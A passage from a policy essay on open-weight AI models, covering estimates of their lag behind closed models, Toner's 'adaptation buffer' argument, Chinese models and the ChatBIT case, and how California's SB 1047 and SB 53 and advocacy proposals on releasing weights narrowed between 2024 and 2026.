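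*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent general figure for the lag, dated 3 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the score of the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days before that date on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared.

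| When | Who | Estimated lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch AI, quoted in Time | About 1 year | The best open models of 2024 |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3.5 months | Average since January 2023 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Average since January 2026 |
| July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months | Hacking only |
| October 2026 | Barry | 6 to 7 months | Hacking only |
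| December 2026 | Raschka | 93 days | The best open model on one day |

Each of these figures measures something different, so they don't show a steady trend. But every estimate since October 2025 is well under a year, much shorter than the two years MIRI suggested to NTIA in 2024.

### Using the delay

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in 2025 that delay is valuable if people use it. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer. They wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, restricting access to the weights of models people could misuse, and building technical safeguards.

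Toner agreed that AI might soon help people carry out catastrophic attacks, that some would try, and that society couldn't reliably stop them, but she disagreed that the answer was to indefinitely prevent the ability from spreading. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. A model that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar finding from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less.

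This is why she thought the comparison with nuclear weapons was misleading. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, governments could at first watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough piece of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Rules against a fixed level of AI ability would likewise get more intrusive and less effective every year.

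Toner proposed treating the time between a closed model gaining an ability and everybody having it as an "adaptation buffer". NTIA's "policymaking runway" was much the same idea, but Toner focused more on the time needed to protect hospitals, power companies and everyone else than on the time needed to write rules for models. Her suggestions included helping infrastructure companies improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment. She presented them as a sketch because she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

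A year earlier, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that it blocks good uses as well as harmful ones. They wanted adaptation to complement such limits, not replace them. Markus Anderljung, who had led the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a co-author.

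#### A worked example

Suppose it would take 12 months to get every DNA supplier to screen its orders, and that work starts when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability in biology. If open models match it four months later, the screening will be

12 − 4 = 8 months late.

Toner thought there were two good ways to gain time. One is to forecast abilities earlier, for example with uplift trials. If testers could see this one coming six months before the closed model had it, the screening would be

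12 − (6 + 4) = 2 months late.

The other option is to delay open releases temporarily, and in this case two more months would be enough. But if the lag is eight months, as *How far behind are open models?* gives for private benchmarks, early warning alone would let the work finish two months before the open model arrived.

#### The case of Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried something like this with Mythos Preview. The trusted defenders who had access found more than 10,000 security flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without human help, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. To fix 10,000 flaws in 120 days, programmers would have had to fix more than 80 a day, and users would still have had to install the updates.

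Those updates can themselves create a danger, because once a fix is published, anyone can examine it and work out the flaw before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied this delay for Mozilla's Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes for six recent versions of Firefox and built working attacks, at a computing cost of roughly $1,000 each. So software companies need to shorten the delay as well as find flaws sooner.

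Defenders can use the same open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. The critic's point is stronger for organizations with few security staff and old equipment, which most need the delay.

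Toner didn't claim that adaptation would always work. Defences may come too late if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a way to make already-public models much better at hacking. She also limited her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, she wrote, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. An advocate who mainly fears losing control of AI could accept everything she said about terrorists and still want limits on the most advanced systems.

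When Toner pressed people who spoke of nonproliferation, she found that many worried about AI takeover at least as much as misuse and wanted open releases delayed by only a year or two. She thought they lost credibility by appearing to ask for permanent control. A temporary delay is much easier to defend than a permanent ban, but it still requires the companies that publish the best open models to wait.

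### The Chinese military and Llama

Until 2025, the American debate was mostly about American weights, and one worry was that China would use them. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters article, reported the best-known example, in which six Chinese researchers turned a Llama model into a military assistant called ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body.

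The researchers fine-tuned the model on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and answer questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. They wrote that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone was using it. Reuters also found a paper by researchers at a Chinese state aircraft company on using Llama 2 to train for airborne electronic warfare, and a separate paper on using Llama in police work.

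Meta's licence prohibits military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorized. But it had little power to enforce the ban, as RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, pointed out. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, questioned how much ChatBIT could do, calling the 100,000 records used to fine-tune it "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens most models learn from. But fine-tuning normally takes only a small amount of data, and Meta had already done the part of the training that requires trillions of tokens.

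A better reason to doubt ChatBIT's importance is that its makers had Chinese alternatives. Reuters identified the underlying model as the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, though it gave the release date of the first LLaMA. Llama 2 13B scores 105 on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's Qwen-14B, a Chinese open model of about the same size released about nine months before the ChatBIT paper, scores 112. The case shows that a licence can't keep published weights away from a foreign army, but it doesn't show that this army gained anything it would otherwise have lacked. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China out of the "cookie jar".

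### DeepSeek-R1 and later Chinese models

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, for anyone to download. OpenAI's o1 had been the leading model of this kind. According to Epoch AI, o1 had beaten the best downloadable model of its time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on a difficult science test. R1 came out about six weeks after the full version of o1 and, according to an analysis on Epoch AI's list, rivalled it at a thirtieth of the cost.

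Estimates differ on how close R1 came to the frontier. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the time of R1's release. On the index that Raschka used, R1 was 130 days behind, counting from the day OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. Llama 3.1 405B had been only 71 days behind. R1 was therefore not clearly the closest an open model had come to the frontier, but it was made by a Chinese company that no American rule on publishing weights could bind. It also unsettled the political debate over restricting open weights.

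R1 also exposed a weakness in the compute thresholds of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the May 2025 version. The threshold in Biden's executive order was

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10²⁴) = 25 times higher.

An American company could have trained and published the same model without reporting it under the order's general threshold. Even DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, was at only about a tenth of that threshold. An identical Chinese rule would have covered neither model.

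Other Chinese companies followed, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but rated it well below the strongest closed American models. Chinese models can also be very cheap to use. In AISI's simulated attack, one run cost about $85 with the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

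By December 2026, the best American open model was Amazon's Ergo. Raschka put it 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the United States had banned all American open models, an attacker could still have downloaded Kimi, and the lag would have stayed at 93 days. (This assumes that Chinese developers would have done as well without American open models to learn from.)

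The result is different for models stronger than Kimi. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the same index, compared with Kimi's 337. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, the lag would have fallen to zero that day. An American limit on weights can therefore still keep open models about three months behind the frontier, but only if it applies to models ahead of the best Chinese open ones.

### A national ban or an international agreement

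Opponents of restriction concluded that unilateral limits had become pointless. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argued that as open models spread, defenders' ability to harden their systems matters more than whether adversaries can get computing power. It expected AI security to resemble fraud prevention, where banks accept that criminals will keep trying and make each attempt harder. It warned that too much emphasis on nonproliferation could weaken American national security.

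An American ban on open weights would achieve little for models that Chinese companies have already matched. It would take useful tools away from researchers and businesses, push some of them towards Chinese models, and leave a determined attacker almost as well equipped as before. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. But this argument doesn't justify an American company releasing a model that is ahead of everyone else's, because the release would give attackers its capabilities sooner.

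Supporters of restriction can argue that if one country's rules can't hold back dangerous weights, several countries have to agree on rules. The United States and China compete over AI, but neither would benefit if a terrorist group used an open model to start a pandemic. They could agree to ban the release of models with a few specified abilities without agreeing on who should lead in AI.

Such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, according to an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It was at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Training a frontier model also has a bottleneck, since it can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Toner thought export controls on chips were realistic at that scale. She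 also thought features built into the chips might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement, though the technology needed much more work.

The chip bottleneck protects only the frontier, because once other developers can reach a dangerous ability with far fewer chips, inspectors would have too many places to watch. An agreement could therefore lengthen the delay, perhaps from a few months to a year or two, but probably couldn't make it permanent. It would also have to cover every country whose companies can train a model close to the frontier. The Next Web reported that, as of 2026, even the American government's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risks left out open ones.

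## How the demands narrowed in legislation and advocacy, 2024 to 2025

On 9 April 2024, less than two weeks after NTIA stopped accepting comments on open weights, the Center for AI Policy announced a model bill, a draft for lawmakers to adapt. It would have required developers of the most capable AI models to get several government permits, including one just to possess the weights. In September 2025, California adopted a law that relied mainly on companies disclosing their safety practices. Between those dates, advocates gave up much of the legal force of their demands, but much less of the underlying principle that a developer should test a powerful model and keep the weights private if publishing them would be too dangerous.

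### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) described a bill to create a federal agency that would regulate frontier AI, monitor hardware and have emergency powers. The bill sorted models into four tiers. The blogger Zvi reviewed the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

| Tier of concern | Which models | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At first, those with less than 10²⁴ FLOP in the final training run | Nothing |
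| Medium | Those with at least 10²⁴ FLOP that don't belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan, test the model every month, and stop if it scores 80% on any of certain benchmarks |
| High | Those with an ability that could pose major security risks, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high | The agency would decide within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

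The threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP was one-hundredth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order and less than twice what Meta had used for the largest LLaMA model. But a model just above it would have needed only registration and monthly tests. Developers would have needed permits only from the high tier up, with separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment.

Panels of three officials would have scored each application. For the weights, they would have looked at how well the developer prevented theft and kept the weights from people without permits. For deployment, they would have considered whether the developer could trace the model's use, keep later fine-tuning from making it more dangerous, and shut it down.

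The bill did not explicitly ban open weights. It told officials to weigh the danger that nobody could take an open model off the market against the benefits of collaborative development, rather than decide automatically. But by Zvi's count, an open model would completely fail five of the eight deployment criteria, and he concluded that a high-concern model with open weights would have to be illegal. He thought this was right, because he saw no way to make such a model safe. The officials might have been more lenient, since the bill left the final judgement to them.

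A critic wrote in *Reason* magazine that the bill would force all open-source projects to track their users. Jason Green-Lowe, the center's executive director, defended the bill by saying that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly. His reply was reassuring for small projects, which wouldn't have needed permits anyway, but it left out how anyone could trace the use of a frontier model after publishing it.

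Under the plan, developers would have been liable for harm even if they had not been careless, and could not have used openness as a defence. Anyone who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could have gone to prison for 10 to 25 years. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the plan an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterwards, and American courts rarely allow one.

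### How SB 1047 changed

California's Senate Bill 1047 got much further. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. The state senate passed it 32 to 1.

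The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) did not require licences. Developers would have assessed their own models, and the state's Attorney General could have sued them. Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and the version lawmakers passed was much less strict on open models than the April version.

| | 16 April 2024 | 5 June 2024 | Final version, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
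| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training, or enough to expect similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing more than $100 million | The same, plus models fine-tuned from these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million |
| Copies the developer must be able to shut down | All those in the possession or control of "a person" | Those held by the developer or a computing provider, except under an open licence | Those the developer controls |
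| When a modified copy becomes someone else's model | Never, unless that person trains a model independently | After fine-tuning with more than 25% of the original computation | After fine-tuning above the limits in the first row |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to qualify for an exemption | "Reasonable assurance", which need not be certainty | "Reasonable care" |
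| Enforcement | Perjury for false certifications, and possible deletion of the weights | The same | No new crimes, and penalties on developers mainly for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat |

#### The shutdown rule

The shutdown rule worried supporters of open models most. If "a person" in the April version meant anybody, no open-weight model could have complied, because Meta can't shut down a copy on a stranger's laptop. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* attributes the June change to this concern. The California Legislature then excluded copies people had received under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms.

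It's unclear how much of a concession the amendment was. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi thought the rule had only ever applied to copies in the developer's own possession, in which case the amendment just clarified the bill. If the critics were right that the rule accidentally banned publishing the most powerful models, the amendment removed that ban.

#### The thresholds

The June version also narrowed the bill by adding the $100 million test and dropping the test based on performance. The April version would have covered a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations if its developer could expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with that many. The June version covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. If the price of computing fell by half, a model that had cost $120 million to train would cost $60 million and no longer be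 covered, however dangerous it was.

Lawmakers expected the thresholds to need changing and let a state agency adjust the computation threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold.

According to the California Assembly committee, the most advanced models of mid-2024 used about a tenth of the computation that SB 1047 set as its threshold. The bill would therefore have applied to the next generation of models, not to any open model that people could already download. The committee noted that the European Union had set a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. That was about the amount the most advanced models used at the time.

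#### Modified copies

Under the April version's rule on fine-tuning, the original developer had to guard against misuse of every copy, no matter how much other people had changed it. Under the later versions, someone who did a great deal of extra training counted as the developer of a new model and would be responsible for it.

The committee doubted that the new limit made sense. It compared leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens:

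(13 × 10¹²) ÷ (2 × 10⁵) = 65 million.

Further training on a 65-millionth of the original amount of text could begin to change a model. The original developer would nevertheless remain responsible until somebody had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify it, almost a third of the threshold for a new model. The committee was not sure that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of changes, and hoped that the agency would correct the limit as evidence improved.

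In August, Wiener added the $10 million test for fine-tuning. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the test among the protections for open source and explains that people who spent less would have no obligations as developers and that no agency could change this. The test protected hobbyists, universities and most companies. But the final definition of a modified copy was poorly drafted. Read literally, it included fine-tuned versions only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that safety advocates feared most. This was probably a mistake, because the bill separately required developers to test for the risks of later modification.

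#### The rule that survived

The bill's safety standard became easier to meet. Under the April version, a developer could avoid many of the bill's duties only if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, even after other people modified it. That was close to the confidence MIRI had asked for in its comment to NTIA. The final version required reasonable care, the ordinary test in negligence law. A company that tested a model thoroughly before publishing it might meet that test even if someone discovered a new way to get dangerous help from the model a year later.

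But the California Legislature kept a rule through every amendment that prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a modified copy would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure.

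That rule applied to open and closed models alike, but in practice it was stricter for open ones. If a model gave novices a lot of help in making a pathogen, a company that ran it as a service could filter requests and check who its customers were, which might reduce the risk enough to release it. Publishing the weights would remove those protections, so the same model might be legal to offer as a service but illegal to publish. The law firm Fenwick also observed that the bill did not target open models specifically but could significantly affect the publication of weights.

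In 2023, Seger and colleagues had similarly proposed that developers assess the risks before releasing a model's weights and withhold them if necessary. The amendments therefore kept the advocates' main demand but weakened its enforcement.

#### When a developer would be liable

The final bill also included a version of the marginal risk test. Suppose that criminals fine-tune a published model and use it to make a biological weapon that kills many people. A court deciding whether the original developer was responsible would have had to ask several questions:

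1. Was the model above the thresholds for computation and cost?
2. Could an ordinary person reasonably have found the same information elsewhere?
3. Did the developer's release of the model cause the harm or materially enable it?
4. Did the developer take reasonable care to test the model and prevent such harm?

The harm would not have counted if an ordinary person could have found the information. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that this limited the bill to marginal risks. The third question protected a developer whose model made no real difference. Calvin's example was an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

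The maximum civil penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages. The maximum penalty for later violations would have been 30%.

### Objections from developers of open models

Wiener wanted the bill to be "light touch". According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he told open-source critics that developers would have to shut down only models in their possession, and that they would not be liable if someone else had significantly fine-tuned the model. The California Assembly committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models people downloaded would not contain a permanent kill switch.

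These answers addressed the fear of a kill switch, and later amendments added them to the bill. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai made a more basic objection in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, which was that the bill repeatedly used "deploy" and "release" without defining them. He wanted the bill to separate publishing weights from running a system, but the final version's rule against making a dangerous model available to the public covered both.

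Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, also objected. In a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, he told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and depended on standards that did not exist. His point about standards was fair, because in 2024 there was no agreed test for whether an open model added an unreasonable risk. A company might have kept a harmless model closed to avoid a lawsuit.

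Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the U.S. House science committee, wrote that the bill had little evidence behind it and would hurt open-source development by making developers liable for what others did with their models. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* quotes her approvingly and adds that the fines would bankrupt any individual or small company. That was a considerable exaggeration, because the bill's duties for developers applied only to those who had spent more than $100 million on training or $10 million on fine-tuning.

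Lofgren's complaint about liability was harder to answer, because the sponsors did want developers to consider what others might do with their models. They narrowed liability to cases where a developer had been careless and the release had made a real difference. Any such liability is too much for people who think the law should punish only the person who misuses a tool, but the final bill was fairly modest by the standards of those who think a company should answer for foreseeable misuse.

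### The veto

The state assembly passed the final bill on 28 August 2024, and the senate approved it the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's reasons for the veto had little to do with open weights. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). He also criticized the bill for not considering whether a system was used in a high-risk environment or for critical decisions (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024).

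Newsom was right that computation is a poor measure of danger. But Wiener had added the cost test in June to reassure startups and open-source developers, which made the bill more vulnerable to Newsom's criticism. A bill that covered smaller models would have alarmed those startups and developers even more. The veto left open whether the state should be able to stop a company from publishing dangerous weights.

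### Disclosure in SB 53

California's next major attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It relies on disclosure and omits SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

According to an analysis of an earlier draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the committee's amendments would have required large developers to publish their capability thresholds, disclose when a model passed one, and document their response. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control, but they would not have had to maintain that ability. To spare smaller startups, the committee limited these duties to companies that had at least $100 million in annual revenue and also met a threshold for training computation.

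A company can comply with such a rule and publish its weights, provided its disclosures are honest. Disclosure may still discourage a reckless release, since a company that admits a model has passed its own danger threshold will have trouble explaining why it published the weights. But if the company publishes them anyway, disclosure only informs the public of the danger, because nobody can withdraw the weights.

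According to Counsel Stack, the enacted law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California still recognized the kind of harm that had motivated SB 1047, but it asked companies to explain how they managed the risk and left the decision about weights to them.

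### The organizations' positions over time

A weaker law doesn't necessarily mean that the people who lobbied for it had changed their minds. Their own statements are better evidence.

| Organization or author | Earlier position | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023: pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 2024: test advanced open-weight models in secure environments, and hold developers responsible for preventing harmful retraining |
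| Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund | May 2023: treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | August 2024: pass SB 1047, with reasonable care and no release at unreasonable risk |
| Markus Anderljung, with different co-authors | July 2023: no open release of potentially dangerous frontier models until it is safe | 2024: limit the spread of dangerous AI where feasible, but also adapt to it |
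| MIRI | March 2024: release weights only with confidence that this won't cause significant harm | September 2025: a co-authored legal study of limits on AI research, open release and API access |
| Center for AI Policy | April 2024: permits for high-concern models, including any near the frontier | April 2025: deployment permits after independent audits, with an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training |

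The Center for AI Policy narrowed its demands the most. Under the 2024 bill, a company that spent $900 million on training a frontier model would have needed permits. The second version, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, would have exempted that company (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Companies it covered would have needed independent auditors to confirm that their safeguards against a catastrophe were adequate before the government allowed deployment.

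The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) acknowledges that the new bill was ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing, but describes it as "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. The center also offered to help congressional offices that wanted to adopt only a small part of the bill. It seems to have been adjusting to what lawmakers would accept rather than becoming less worried.

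The Future of Life Institute moved from a broad demand to narrower ones that dealt more directly with open weights. Its 2023 letter asked for a pause in training, whether or not a company planned to publish the weights. In 2024, the institute recommended rules specifically for open models. It also supported the ENFORCE Act, a bill on export controls, but wanted Congress to make sure that publishing weights did not become a loophole (Future of Life Institute). If a company needed a licence to send weights to another country but not to post them online, it could avoid the licence by posting them.

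The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement proposed no policy that the center could later narrow. The center's political arm then supported an ambitious state bill and made concessions to get it passed. When the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote about nonproliferation with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in 2025, he still wanted to restrict access to the weights of models that people could misuse.

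MIRI showed no sign of softening. Scher, who worked for MIRI, co-wrote *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which considered the legal obstacles to constraining dangerous AI. Mark and Scher thought the First Amendment's protection of speech probably covered a model's algorithms but not its weights. They also thought that restricting open release or API access would be a prior restraint, much as Duffield had said of the Center for AI Policy's bill. MIRI would have had little reason to work out how to defend such restrictions in court if it were losing interest in them.

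### Why the demands narrowed

The timing suggests that weak evidence of uplift did not lead advocates to soften their demands. The Center for AI Policy proposed its permits three months after the RAND and OpenAI trials of January 2024 produced such evidence, and narrowed them in 2025, when the evidence about models' knowledge was getting stronger.

The SB 1047 amendments don't fit this explanation well either. The bill kept biological weapons among its critical harms throughout. In August, the sponsors even tightened an exception for public information so that it covered only what an ordinary person could reasonably find. Calvin explained that a model should count if it pieced together obscure virology papers into a weapon. The lack of evidence had more influence on officials such as Lofgren, and on NTIA, which made it the main reason for not recommending restrictions.

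Political opposition explains the timing and content of the amendments much better. If it drove the changes, we would expect advocates to give way where they needed votes and on the points their opponents complained about. Wiener limited the shutdown rule after open-source developers objected to it. After complaints about enforcement and bureaucracy, he removed the penalty of perjury, the planned regulatory division and the fines for violations that did no harm. Calvin credited the changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Most of these concessions came before the veto, so they are better described as bargaining than as defeat.

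The veto probably affected what came next. Newsom had said that SB 1047 covered too few models, but SB 53 lightened the duties instead of extending them to small models. This suggests that its supporters paid at least as much attention to the strength of the opposition as to the governor's stated reason. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill also fits this pattern. MIRI was not trying to pass a particular bill, so it had less reason to compromise.

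The spread of foreign open models came too late to explain the changes to SB 1047, because DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025. It came early enough to influence the Center for AI Policy's second bill, but that bill moved in an odd direction for a response to R1. SB 1047 treated 10²⁶ operations as costing about $100 million. At that price, the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimated for the May 2025 version of R1 would have cost

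$100 million × (4 × 10²⁴ ÷ 10²⁶) = $4 million.

The group exempted everyone who spent less than $1 billion, which it is unlikely to have done if R1 had taught it that cheap models could be dangerous. It may have wanted to avoid burdening American companies that competed with Chinese ones, but the only reason given in the announcement was to let innovation flourish. Foreign competition better explains the arguments made outside these organizations, for example by the International Center for Law & Economics, which preferred hardening defences to restricting access.

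Another possibility is that the advocates' demands were already narrow. Their proposals before and after 2024 largely share the condition that only dangerous models be restricted. Anderljung et al. and Seger et al. took this position in 2023, SB 1047 would have applied it in 2024, and MIRI's standard for release was also conditional.

But the Center for AI Policy's exemption was a real change, and so was the move from banning dangerous releases in SB 1047 to requiring disclosure in SB 53. The most likely explanation is that most of the organizations kept a principle that had always been conditional, but compromised on how strictly the law should enforce it because they could not win enough political support.

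### Proposals in 2026

In 2026, control over releases increased again, though not through the laws that advocates had proposed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models using criteria it had not specified. By then, three states had laws requiring frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a plan for federal legislation.

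This is in some ways stronger than what the advocates had wanted from SB 1047, because the government intervenes before a release. It is also less predictable, because it lacks the published results and preset thresholds that NTIA had wanted. A developer that doesn't know the criteria can't design a model to meet them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are preventing a catastrophe or favouring one company over another.

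Mozilla reported that Washington policymakers debated an outright ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. By then, open models had improved quickly at hacking, which was as much of a worry as biological risks.

The Future of Life Institute turned to liability. In July, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) presented a model bill for state legislatures that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint and several liability across the companies that build and sell an AI system, so an injured person could collect the full damages from any one of those responsible. Stuart Russell had raised the possibility in 2023 of liability for people who publish dangerous models, and Gopal and colleagues had wanted compulsory insurance.

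If courts applied such a law to open-weight models, it could be a strong deterrent. The person who misused a model might be anonymous or have no money, which would leave the developer as the obvious party to sue. The developer would probably reply that the model was safe when released and that someone else's fine-tuning made it dangerous. A court would then have to decide whether a product is defective if people can remove its safeguards for a few hundred dollars.
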